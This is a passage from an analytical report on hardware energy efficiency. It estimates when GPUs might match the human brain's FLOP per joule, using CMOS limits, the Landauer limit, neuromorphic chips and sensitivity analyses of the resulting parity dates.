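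Memory efficiency has roughly matched or beaten its trend, depending on Rubin's power draw. The H100 can read 4.8 × 10^9 bytes per joule, and a doubling time of 3.92 years would bring that to 9.7 × 10^9 by late 2026. Rubin reaches 12.2 × 10^9 at 1,800 watts, or 9.6 × 10^9 at 2,300 watts.

Two chips aren't enough to establish a new trend, especially as their power figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance buyers got per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Energy efficiency may also improve in steps, and the H100 was one of the most efficient chips of its time, so gains measured from it look smaller. Still, a chip would already need to be about 2.6 times as efficient as Rubin to return to the 2-year doubling line at FP16.

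## Whether the trend can last until parity

Conventional chips can probably improve enough to match the middle estimate of the brain's energy efficiency. At 8-bit precision, NVIDIA's Rubin would have to become about 5 times as efficient, and a model by Ho and colleagues implies that conventional chips could reach about 120 times Rubin's efficiency. But if matching the brain's computation takes 10^17 FLOP/s, conventional chips will more likely reach their limit before they match the brain's efficiency.

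### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a technology in which transistors work as switches that connect each wire either to a supply voltage, which represents 1, or to ground, which represents 0. The chip changes a 0 to a 1 by charging the wire and the transistors it controls, and changes it back by letting the charge drain away. The charge that the wire and those transistors hold per volt is their capacitance, C. One full cycle at a supply voltage V uses C × V² joules, all of which becomes heat.

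Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that transistors and wires each account for up to half of the energy. In their simulations, one switch of a state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). A multiply-add takes thousands of switches plus the wiring between them, so the arithmetic circuits alone use 0.1 to 5 picojoules. Moving data can use more energy than the arithmetic. By Ho and colleagues' figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5.

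Wires have become more important to energy efficiency because transistors have lost capacitance as they shrank, while a millimetre of wire has about as much as it had in 2007. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

Transistors also leak current when they are off. When the smallest features on a chip were a micrometre across, leakage used about 0.01% as much power as switching. At 100 nanometres it used about 10% as much, and in the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to use more power than switching by the end of the decade. That didn't happen, largely because manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors whose raised channel lets them shut off the current more completely. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if each leaked as much as an older type did, but only about a hundredth of a watt if each leaked as much as an early FinFET.

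### The end of Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling worked because engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. Suppose every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance then falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, so each switch uses about 2.8 times less energy. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as fast, so power per unit area stays the same.

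If the voltage stays fixed, the same step reduces the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, which is half a doubling of efficiency instead of one and a half. The slowdown Koomey found after 2000 was milder than this threefold drop, presumably because designers found savings elsewhere.

The voltage stopped falling because, at room temperature, heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross a transistor's barrier even when the transistor is off. Changing the current by a factor of ten takes 60 millivolts even in an ideal transistor, so lowering the turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Supply voltages are now around 0.7 volts, and Mamaluy and colleagues describe voltage scaling as effectively over. New generations of transistors still use less energy per switch, but only because they have lower capacitance.

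### Why precision is running out

GPUs have gained much of their efficiency since 2012 from smaller number formats, which can't shrink much further. Designers can halve a 4-bit format only twice, to 2 bits and then 1. Even if each halving cut the energy to a quarter, efficiency would rise only 16-fold, or four doublings.

The real savings would be much smaller. The scale factors that make 4-bit numbers usable add half a bit to each number, which increases the size of a 4-bit number by an eighth but that of a 2-bit number by a quarter. A 2-bit number also has only four possible values, so a network might need more weights to make up for the coarser rounding, which would increase the FLOP needed for the same work.

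Training needs more numerical precision than running a finished network, because it adds many tiny, noisy corrections to each weight, and a coarse format rounds them away. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the physical limits of brains and chips, estimates that stored weights need about 8 bits during learning even if the calculations use 4. He expects the industry to stop reducing precision at about 4 bits.

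Lowering precision further would also weaken the comparison with the brain. If a synapse stores about 4.7 bits, a 2-bit operation does less than a synapse, so a chip that reached the brain target with 2-bit operations would not really have matched the brain.

### The CMOS ceiling

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the efficiency of the best chip that CMOS could ever provide. They leave out leakage, because they calculate that future transistors could keep it well below the other losses in most cases. That leaves the transistors and the wires:

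energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

They then give each quantity a range of values that an ideal chip might achieve.

| Quantity | Present chips | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 to 5 × 10^-17 J | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit FLOP | – | 30 to 3,000 |
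| Average wire length | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-10 F | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The present energy per switch comes from Mamaluy and colleagues and the other entries from Ho and colleagues.

Earlier analyses that Ho and colleagues cite put the minimum energy per switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules. The lower end is about ten times the Landauer limit, because a bit that holds less energy would flip too often from random heat. Mamaluy and colleagues set the floor for reliable logic at about 4 × 10^-19 joules, within this range.

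To count switches, Ho and colleagues start from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 to allow for further optimization. They get the low figure of 30 because typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle. For the high figure of 3,000, they assume that control and other overhead require ten times as many transistors and that all of them switch.

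An overhead of ten seems realistic based on the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those 148,000 serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

The model has at least one wire charging for every switch, so the number of wires has the same range as the number of switches. Ho and colleagues infer a wire length of about 240 nanometres per transistor from the H100's power consumption. This is five times the gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates) of a leading manufacturing process, which is 48 nanometres. They assume that the factor of five will hold as transistors shrink. The upper end of their wire-length range uses a gate pitch of 38 nanometres, which an industry roadmap projects for 2037, and the lower end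 uses 2.5 nanometres, about five atomic spacings in silicon.

Capacitance per metre is harder to reduce. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four, so the tenfold reduction at the optimistic end would need other changes too.

Voltage matters most because it is squared in the formula. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. This would cause errors, and the extra circuits needed to correct them would probably cancel the energy savings. Studies of real circuits find the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts, and some engineers think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum.

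Ho and colleagues draw a random value from each range log-uniformly, calculate the energy per FLOP and repeat this many times. They also add random correlations, which widen the spread, because some of the quantities may depend on each other in unknown ways. The resulting efficiencies have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If they follow a log-normal distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of five of that mean.

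If energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 8 bits and 2.9 × 10^14 at 16. The 16-bit ceiling is 207 times the H100's efficiency, and the summary by Ho and colleagues gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Rubin is slightly closer to the ceiling and could improve about 130-fold at 16 bits, 120-fold at 8 and 240-fold at 4 before reaching it, or roughly seven or eight doublings.

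The paper's intermediate result for the wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, is wrong because it was calculated by multiplying by the voltage once instead of squaring it. The correct range is 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The simulation seems unaffected, because its published result is higher than this error would allow. With the voltage unsquared, the middle values of all the ranges give 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and the simulation's uncertainty could only lower that figure.

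The ceiling is optimistic in one important way, because the model includes only the wires inside the arithmetic units. Reading a 4-bit number from main memory now takes about 20 picojoules, nearly 100,000 times the 0.2 femtojoules that a 4-bit FLOP would use at the ceiling. A chip could approach the ceiling only on work that reuses each number a great many times.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a much lower ceiling on efficiency, with a CMOS minimum of about 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their model's middle result is 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits. Rubin already uses only 52 femtojoules per FLOP at its 4-bit peak, so 100 femtojoules cannot be a limit for low-precision arithmetic.

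### The chance that the ceiling comes first

If the human brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the target efficiency is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, about a sixth of the 16-bit ceiling. If it needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the target is 1.7 times the ceiling. The ceiling is uncertain, so either target could fall on the other side of it.

The table gives the chance that the ceiling is below the brain target, assuming the ceiling is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve). At 16 bits, the median estimate of the ceiling is 5.8 times the lower target, or 0.76 orders of magnitude above it. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the target is 1.09 standard deviations below the median, which gives a chance of about 14%.

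| Brain compute estimate | Brain target | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J | 14% | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^14 FLOP/J | 63% | 30% | 8% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 96% | 82% | 52% |

The 8-bit column fits the brain best if Carlsmith is right that 8-bit operations would be adequate. In that column, the ceiling is unlikely to stop the trend before parity if matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, but it probably would at 10^17. If every order of magnitude in Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17, is equally likely, the overall chance of this is about 17%, or 31% with 16-bit arithmetic.

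These percentages assume that the ranges in the model are right, that energy scales with the square of precision, that the brain uses 20 watts and that hardware stays within conventional CMOS. They also compare the brain with a chip running at peak performance. Assuming that real workloads sustain only a tenth of that peak would affect the results more than the exact shape of the distribution does. Each percentage would be replaced by the one in the row below, so the 8-bit figure for a 10^15 FLOP/s brain would rise from 2.5% to 30%.

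Efficiency may not keep doubling at the present rate until parity, even if its ceiling is above the level parity requires. Gains would probably become harder to find as chips approached the ceiling, so the doubling time could lengthen well before progress stopped.

### The Landauer limit

The CMOS ceiling depends on how engineers build chips, but the Landauer limit applies to any machine that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer published it in 1961. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of a system and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings must gain what the bit loses. They gain it as heat, in the amount

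k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. One joule can therefore pay for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

This is not a limit in FLOP/J, because the number of erasures per FLOP depends on the method. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by DaemonicSigil, gives the example of adding two n-bit numbers. Keeping the sum and discarding the two inputs erases about n bits. By similar reasoning, multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than their 16 bits, so a perfect machine could do at least 2 × 10^19 such multiplications per joule.

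Real chips are far from this for two reasons. Each switch uses 10^3 to 10^6 times the Landauer limit, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), and each FLOP takes many switches, because the circuit produces and discards many intermediate bits. At its peak 16-bit throughput, the H100 uses as much energy per FLOP as erasing 240 million bits would take at the limit.

If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, starting from the most efficient supercomputer of 2022, it would reach the Landauer limit in about 2080. That date depends on how many bits each FLOP is assumed to erase. El Capitan achieved 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP/J in 2024, by Sharma's figures. If each FLOP erased one bit, El Capitan's successors would need 32.5 doublings to reach the limit, which would take until about 2108. Reaching it in 2080 requires each FLOP to erase about 2,000 bits.

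That number is plausible for 64-bit arithmetic. Scaling up the smallest multiplier in Ho and colleagues' model gives about 7,700 switches per 64-bit FLOP, and if each switch erases one bit, the date becomes 2075. But the CMOS ceiling would stop the trend long before then. The middle estimate of the ceiling, scaled to 64 bits, is about 310 times El Capitan's efficiency. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, it would reach that level by about 2046.

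The limits of present technology are thus still far from the limits of physics. Koomey, in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, recalls that in 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that the electricity used per computation could fall by a factor of 10^11. When Koomey wrote, the industry had achieved less than five of those eleven orders of magnitude.

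### Whether the brain is already near the limit

If the brain itself were close to a physical limit, hardware could match it only by approaching the same limit, and could not go much further. Cannell has argued for a version of this, partly to rebut forecasts of a sudden jump in AI capability. The argument has five premises:

1. The parts of a computer can't shrink much below a few nanometres, the size of small molecules.

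2. At that size, random heat flips bits, so reliable computing takes much more energy than the Landauer limit. By Cannell's figures, a bit held with 0.1 electronvolts flips about once in a hundred operations, and one held with 1 electronvolt almost never does. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, and the Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts.)

3. A wire is a row of such parts, each of which copies its input to its output, so a signal uses at least that much energy for every nanometre it travels.

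4. Reversible computers, which avoid the loss by not erasing bits, would be too large, slow or error-prone to be practical.

5. A synapse does the work of a multiplication at about 8 bits, as well as storing and updating its own weight.

Cannell uses the third premise to calculate that wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, depending on the voltage, which is close to the measured figure for chips. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, so it needs about 1 watt for communication if each wire carries 10 bits per second. Cannell uses the fifth premise to calculate that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 of them per second need 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell takes the brain's power to be about 10 watts, which is within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum.

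The premise about wires attracted the most criticism. DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit does not erase it and so requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include both brains and GPUs. In his view, light can carry signals with much less loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the short connections that dominate a chip. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and not simply thermodynamic limits.

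The physicist Steven Byrnes denied that the premise holds even for ordinary wires. In his example, the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Because the wire's segments are never in different states, they are not separate bits to copy and erase, and Landauer's reasoning does not apply to each nanometre.

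A counterexample then came from ordinary cable. Ege Erdil, one of the co-authors of the CMOS ceiling model, suggested checking whether a real cable broke Cannell's bound, and another participant did the calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. Information theory puts its capacity at about 160 billion bits per second:

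0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits/s × 10^5 mm) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre

This is about 0.06 femtojoules, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10. Cannell replied that large cables can go below the bound because they spread each bit over a much larger space, and that he had intended the bound as a trade-off between size and energy for wires packed as densely as on a chip.

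Byrnes has a different explanation for why chip wires use about as much energy as Cannell's formula predicts. Ordinary transistors need around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and engineers use the same voltage for the wires, although a signal of less than a millivolt could carry a bit along a wire. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires lose something like a million times more energy than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or switches that respond to much lower voltages could in principle avoid most of this loss, and researchers have tested some of the components in laboratories. Byrnes did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

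The organizer of the prize contest where much of this debate took place had earlier given a talk on Cannell's views. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he says he has become much more sceptical of them and thinks the model of wires as rows of tiles is probably invalid. He describes himself as a layman, but the cable calculation is simple enough to check, and it rules out a general physical limit.

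The premise about synapses is weak for a different reason. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that transmitting one spike at a synapse involves about 10,000 messenger molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must pump back. He doubted that such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that an analog device needs many particles to be precise. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so distinguishing 2^b levels takes roughly 4^b particles, or about 65,000 for 8 bits.

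Under the same formula, the result is very sensitive to precision. At the 4.7 bits that one study found in a synapse, the formula gives only about 700 particles, and the minimum energy is nearly 100 times lower than at 8 bits. Cannell argues for 8 bits from the precision that artificial networks need for learning, but a synapse may not need the same precision.

Experts Open Philanthropy consulted for Carlsmith's report also thought the brain was far from the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its axon. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, about seven million times the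 Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

Even so, Cannell's number for conventional hardware may be about right. His 10^-15 joules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition is close to the 1.7 × 10^-15 joules that the middle CMOS ceiling implies for the same operations. At that ceiling, an 8-bit chip would be about 23 times as efficient as a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Conventional chips could then pass the brain by one or two orders of magnitude rather than six.

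### Roadmaps

The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the engineering society IEEE publishes, is cautious about transistors. As Ho and colleagues report, it projects that the gate pitch will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, that the supply voltage will be 0.6 volts and that the capacitance of wires will not improve. If wire length follows gate pitch, the energy needed to charge each transistor's wiring falls by a factor of

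(48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 1.7

That is less than one doubling in 15 years. Rubin must become about 5 times more efficient at 8 bits to reach the middle brain target, so a further factor of 3 would have to come from better design, such as fewer switches per operation. Designers have found larger savings before, but the largest were one-time gains from Tensor Cores and lower precision.

The US Department of Energy has a much more ambitious roadmap. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, it aims to improve the energy efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold within a decade and 1,000-fold within two. The first target requires efficiency to double every 1.5 years, about as fast as it did before 2000. The roadmap is a goal rather than a forecast, and a 1,000-fold gain over Rubin at 8 bits would put efficiency at eight times the middle CMOS ceiling. In the model, the chance that the ceiling is that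 high is only about 10%.

Mamaluy and colleagues conclude that better digital switches alone cannot deliver such gains. They set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for a whole system, including memory and cooling, which is 100 to 10,000 times below their estimate for today's systems. Even the most efficient 8-bit digital multiply-add barely falls within that range, before counting memory.

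### Hardware outside the ceiling

Ho and colleagues define CMOS narrowly, so their ceiling applies only to digital chips that separate memory from logic, represent bits with electric charge and erase information as they work. Several kinds of hardware fall outside that definition.

Computing in memory avoids moving the weights between memory and processor by doing the arithmetic where they are stored. In a common design, each weight is the electrical conductance of a tiny device where a row wire crosses a column wire. When voltages are applied to the rows, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The circuit therefore does all the multiplications and additions at once, much as a neuron adds up its inputs.

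Neuromorphic chips also copy other features of the brain, especially the way it sends a signal only when a neuron fires. Katti and colleagues compile measured results from chips dating from 2014 to 2023. The table lists these results, in 10^12 operations per joule, beside the GPUs' dense peaks.

| Chip | Type | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | Digital, spiking | 0.4 (synaptic operations) |
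| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | Mixed analog and digital | 0.009 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | 6.4 |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital, spiking | 15 |
| HERMES (IBM), higher precision | Analog, in memory | 2.5 |
| HERMES (IBM), lower precision | Analog, in memory | 9.8 |
| NVIDIA H100, 8 bits | GPU | 2.8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 8 bits | GPU | 9.7 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 4 bits | GPU | 19.4 |

Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 5.65, which assumes sparsity. The dense figure is more favorable to Loihi 2, making it about five times as efficient as the H100. But Rubin has since closed most of that lead at 8 bits and overtaken Loihi 2 at 4 bits. The comparison is rough because the chips perform different operations at different precisions, but it doesn't suggest that neuromorphic hardware has avoided the limits on GPUs.

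This is expected for the digital designs. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that neuromorphic chips made from digital CMOS have the same device limits as any other CMOS chip. The chips' advantage comes from skipping unnecessary work and moving less data, so it depends on the task. This could help them more than the table suggests, because the CMOS ceiling leaves out memory traffic, and a chip that avoids this traffic could get much closer to the ceiling in real use.

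TrueNorth allows the most direct comparison with biology because its makers counted synaptic operations. It performs 4 × 10^11 per joule. *More than MACs* estimates from a synaptic count that the brain performs 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 per joule, or 9 to 90 times as many. Each of TrueNorth's million neurons uses about 65 nanowatts, roughly 280 times as much as the average neuron in the brain, and has only 256 synapses.

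HERMES is more promising evidence for analog computing. IBM made it with a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the one used for the H100, and in its lower-precision mode it matches Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency. But it performs only 6.3 × 10^13 operations per second, compared with Rubin's 1.75 × 10^16. Its stored weights also vary from device to device, and each takes up a lot of space. Analog designs could in theory be much more efficient, because a multiply-add needs only a handful of charge transfers instead of thousands of switches. Mamaluy and colleagues expect one such design to use 1 to 100 femtojoules at the device level, but say that building it will require transistors and wires optimized for different properties.

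Software is another obstacle, because networks that communicate by spikes are hard to train and few commercial programs benefit from them. Katti and colleagues think that neuromorphic chips suit sensors, drones and robots in the near term, and that data centres are unlikely to install them alongside GPUs soon.

Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could also get below the Landauer limit. A reversible computer never discards information, so it can in principle recover the energy in each bit instead of turning it into heat. One way to do this is to charge and discharge wires slowly. Ho and colleagues say this would require substantial redesign to keep signals synchronized. Cannell adds that the machine has to keep or undo every intermediate result, and that it can't clean up noise by erasing it, as ordinary chips do at every step. Correcting the errors that build up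 would itself require erasure. In 2023 he described the field as little more than one researcher and a few students. Katti and colleagues' comparison includes no reversible chip.

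## The resulting dates and what moves them most

If matching the brain's computation takes 10^15 FLOP/s and GPU efficiency doubles every two years, GPUs will match the brain's energy efficiency at 16-bit precision in about 2033, extrapolating from the H100, or about 2036, extrapolating from Rubin. Other defensible assumptions give dates from several years ago to 2060. Some give no meaningful date, because they require more efficiency than present chip technology can probably reach.

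### The base case

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts sets a target of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The H100's 16-bit peak is 1.41 × 10^12 FLOP/J, so

G = 5 × 10^13 ÷ (1.41 × 10^12) = 35.4

log2(35.4) = 5.14 doublings

5.14 × 2 years = 10.3 years

The H100 came out in September 2022, which puts parity at the start of 2033.

Rubin, at 1,800 watts, has a 16-bit peak of 2.22 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Closing the remaining 22.5-fold gap takes 4.49 doublings, or 9.0 years. Counting from late 2026, hardware matches the brain's efficiency in about 2036.

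The newer chip gives a date 2.9 years later than the older one because 16-bit efficiency rose by only 57% in the 4.2 years between them. That is 0.65 doublings, which would take 1.3 years at the assumed rate of one doubling every two years.

According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Rubin has 40% more processing cores than Blackwell and a 25% faster clock, which help at every precision. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the Tensor Cores, but only for FP8 and FP4. The two starting points therefore give similar dates at 8 bits, early 2031 from the H100 and mid-2031 from Rubin.

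Chu and colleagues also say the two power ratings reported for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, are software settings on the same chip, the first for the best performance per watt and the second for the highest speed. If Rubin reaches its listed speed only at 2,300 watts, the base-case date moves another eight months later.

The choice of starting chip therefore matters less than the doubling time it implies. If 16-bit efficiency kept improving only as fast as it did from the H100 to Rubin, GPUs would not match the brain's efficiency at that precision until the 2050s.

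### Dates for other brain estimates and doubling times

The dates in the table are extrapolated from Rubin's 16-bit peak in late 2026 and rounded to the nearest year. Each column uses a different doubling time. A dagger marks targets above the median CMOS ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

| Brain compute estimate | 1.57 years | 2 years | 2.6 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
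| 10^13 FLOP/s | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 2039† | 2043† | 2047† | 2050† |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2044† | 2049† | 2056† | 2060† |

Daggers mark dates the formula gives even though conventional chips will more likely than not never reach the required efficiency at 16 bits. If efficiency doubles every two years, it would reach the median ceiling in about 2041. The ceiling is about four times higher at 8 bits, which would remove the daggers from the 10^16 row but not from the 10^17 row. Rubin's 8-bit peak already exceeds the target for 10^14 FLOP/s.

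Higher estimates of the brain's computation take the formula even further beyond the range where its dates are meaningful. Liang uses 10^18 operations per second on 25 watts, which gives 2055 at a two-year doubling time, but that target is about 140 times the median 16-bit ceiling. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for emulating a human brain, depending on how much biological detail is needed. For 10^30, the formula gives 2135, but a 20-watt machine would have to perform 5 × 10^28 operations per joule. That is over a hundred million times the number of bits that a joule can erase at the Landauer limit.

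### Sensitivity to each input

The date depends on the gap and the doubling time through one product, D × log2(G). Making the gap ten times larger adds

D × log2(10G) − D × log2(G) = D × log2(10) = 3.32 × D years

Making the doubling time one year longer adds

(D + 1) × log2(G) − D × log2(G) = log2(G) years

With a doubling time of D = 2 years, each order of magnitude in the brain estimate moves the date by 6.6 years, so the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s moves it by about 27 years. For the middle brain estimate, changing the doubling time from 1.57 to 3 years moves the date by 1.43 × log2(G) years, which is 7.4 years starting from the H100 and 6.4 starting from Rubin. In a forecast that starts from Rubin, an error of about a year and a half in the doubling time moves the date as much as a tenfold error in the brain estimate.

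The effects multiply, so a pessimistic value for one input makes the date more sensitive to the other. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the choice of doubling time changes the date by less than two years, because the gap is only a little over one doubling. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it changes the date by 16 years. Similarly, the dates for the lowest and highest brain estimates are 21 years apart if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, but 40 years apart if it doubles every 3 years.

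The brain's power hardly matters by comparison. Going from 25 watts to 10 delays parity by 2.6 years at D = 2.

### Precision and sustained efficiency

The choice of chip figure also changes the date by several years. Every row in the table uses the middle brain estimate and counts from Rubin, and all but the last use a two-year doubling time.

| Measure of present efficiency | FLOP/J | Gap | Parity date |
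|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak | 1.9 × 10^13 | 2.6 | 2030 |
| FP8 peak | 9.7 × 10^12 | 5.1 | 2032 |
| FP16 peak | 2.2 × 10^12 | 22.5 | 2036 |
| FP8 at half of peak, with data-centre overhead | 2.0 × 10^12 | 25 | 2036 |
| Sharma's sustained figure | 10^12 | 50 | 2038 |
| Memory-limited, 8-bit weights used once | 2.1 × 10^10 | 2,300 | 2071 |

Switching from FP16 to FP4 brings the date forward by 6.3 years, because Rubin is 8.75 times as efficient at FP4 as at FP16. On the B200, the same switch would bring it forward by only four years. The switch can be made only once, so extrapolating from the FP4 figure requires a doubling time for a fixed precision.

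Using the 50 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for running trained models, instead of the dense 35, would move the FP4 date another year earlier. Rubin reaches the higher figure by detecting and skipping zeros as it processes the data, so its speed depends on how many zeros there are. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well in practice.

Using sustained instead of peak efficiency makes the date later. Sharma's figure of 10^12 FLOP/J is almost ten times lower than Rubin's FP8 peak, which adds 6.6 years. The FP16 peak is close to what Rubin might sustain at 8 bits once the rest of the data centre's power is included. The base-case date of 2036 is therefore a reasonable guess for real 8-bit workloads too, if efficiency doubles every two years. If it doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, as seems to happen when precision is fixed, the date for those workloads becomes 2038 to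 2041.

The last row is a worst case, in which a program uses each weight it reads from memory for a single multiply-add. NVIDIA now lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second, below its earlier target of 22 × 10^12, which Chu and colleagues had warned in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach. At 1,800 watts, the listed bandwidth allows 2.1 × 10^10 FLOP/J. Memory bandwidth per joule has doubled only every 3.92 years, so the lower starting figure and the slower trend both delay the date. Sharing weights among many users would avoid most of this delay, but a 20-watt machine running one brain-like program could not do that.

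### A simulation with a ceiling

A simulation can vary all the inputs at once, rather than two at a time as a table does. It draws a random value for each input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) did this for a forecast based on price. A similar simulation for energy might use the inputs below, each with a log-normal distribution, and keep Rubin's 8-bit peak fixed at 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

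| Input | Middle value | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Brain compute estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Brain power | 20 W | 17 to 24 |
| Sustained share of a chip's peak | 30% | 12% to 77% |
| Doubling time | 2.5 years | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| CMOS ceiling at 8 bits | 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 8.5 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 |

Each draw then goes through four steps:

1. Divide the brain compute estimate by the brain's power to get the target.
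2. Multiply both Rubin's peak and the ceiling by the sustained share, since neither is reachable in full by a real workload.
3. If the target is below Rubin's sustained efficiency, record that hardware has already passed it. If it is above the sustained ceiling, record "never on CMOS".
4. Otherwise, calculate the date from the formula.

With these inputs, hardware has already passed the brain in about 16% of draws, passes it at a future date in 57%, and never passes it on CMOS in 27%. The chance of parity is about 25% by 2030, 57% by 2040 and 71% by 2050, after which it barely rises. The median date is 2037.

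That median counts a "never" as later than any year. Leaving those draws out would make the median earlier, at 2033, even though parity is hardest in those cases. If the ceiling were lower, more of the late dates would drop out and the median of the rest would be earlier still, which would wrongly make parity look closer. An average year would be infinite if it included even one "never".

Some versions of the simulation have no median year because more than half of the draws never reach parity. For example, raising the middle brain estimate to 10^16 FLOP/s, with everything else unchanged, increases the share of "never" draws from 27% to 54%. In such cases, the probability of "never on CMOS" is the more informative result. That probability does not cover analog or reversible hardware, which could reach parity later.

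The percentages depend on the chosen distributions, mainly the one for the brain, which accounts for about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap. Better measurements of GPUs would therefore do little to narrow the result. The simulation also treats the inputs as independent, although low ceilings should probably go with long doubling times.

### A trend that slows

The formula assumes that efficiency keeps doubling at the same rate until it stops. A gradual slowdown is more plausible. Suppose instead that efficiency starts at half a doubling a year, the two-year rate, and that this rate shrinks by a fixed percentage r each year. After t years, the number of doublings is

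0.5 × (1 − (1 − r)^t) ÷ (−ln(1 − r))

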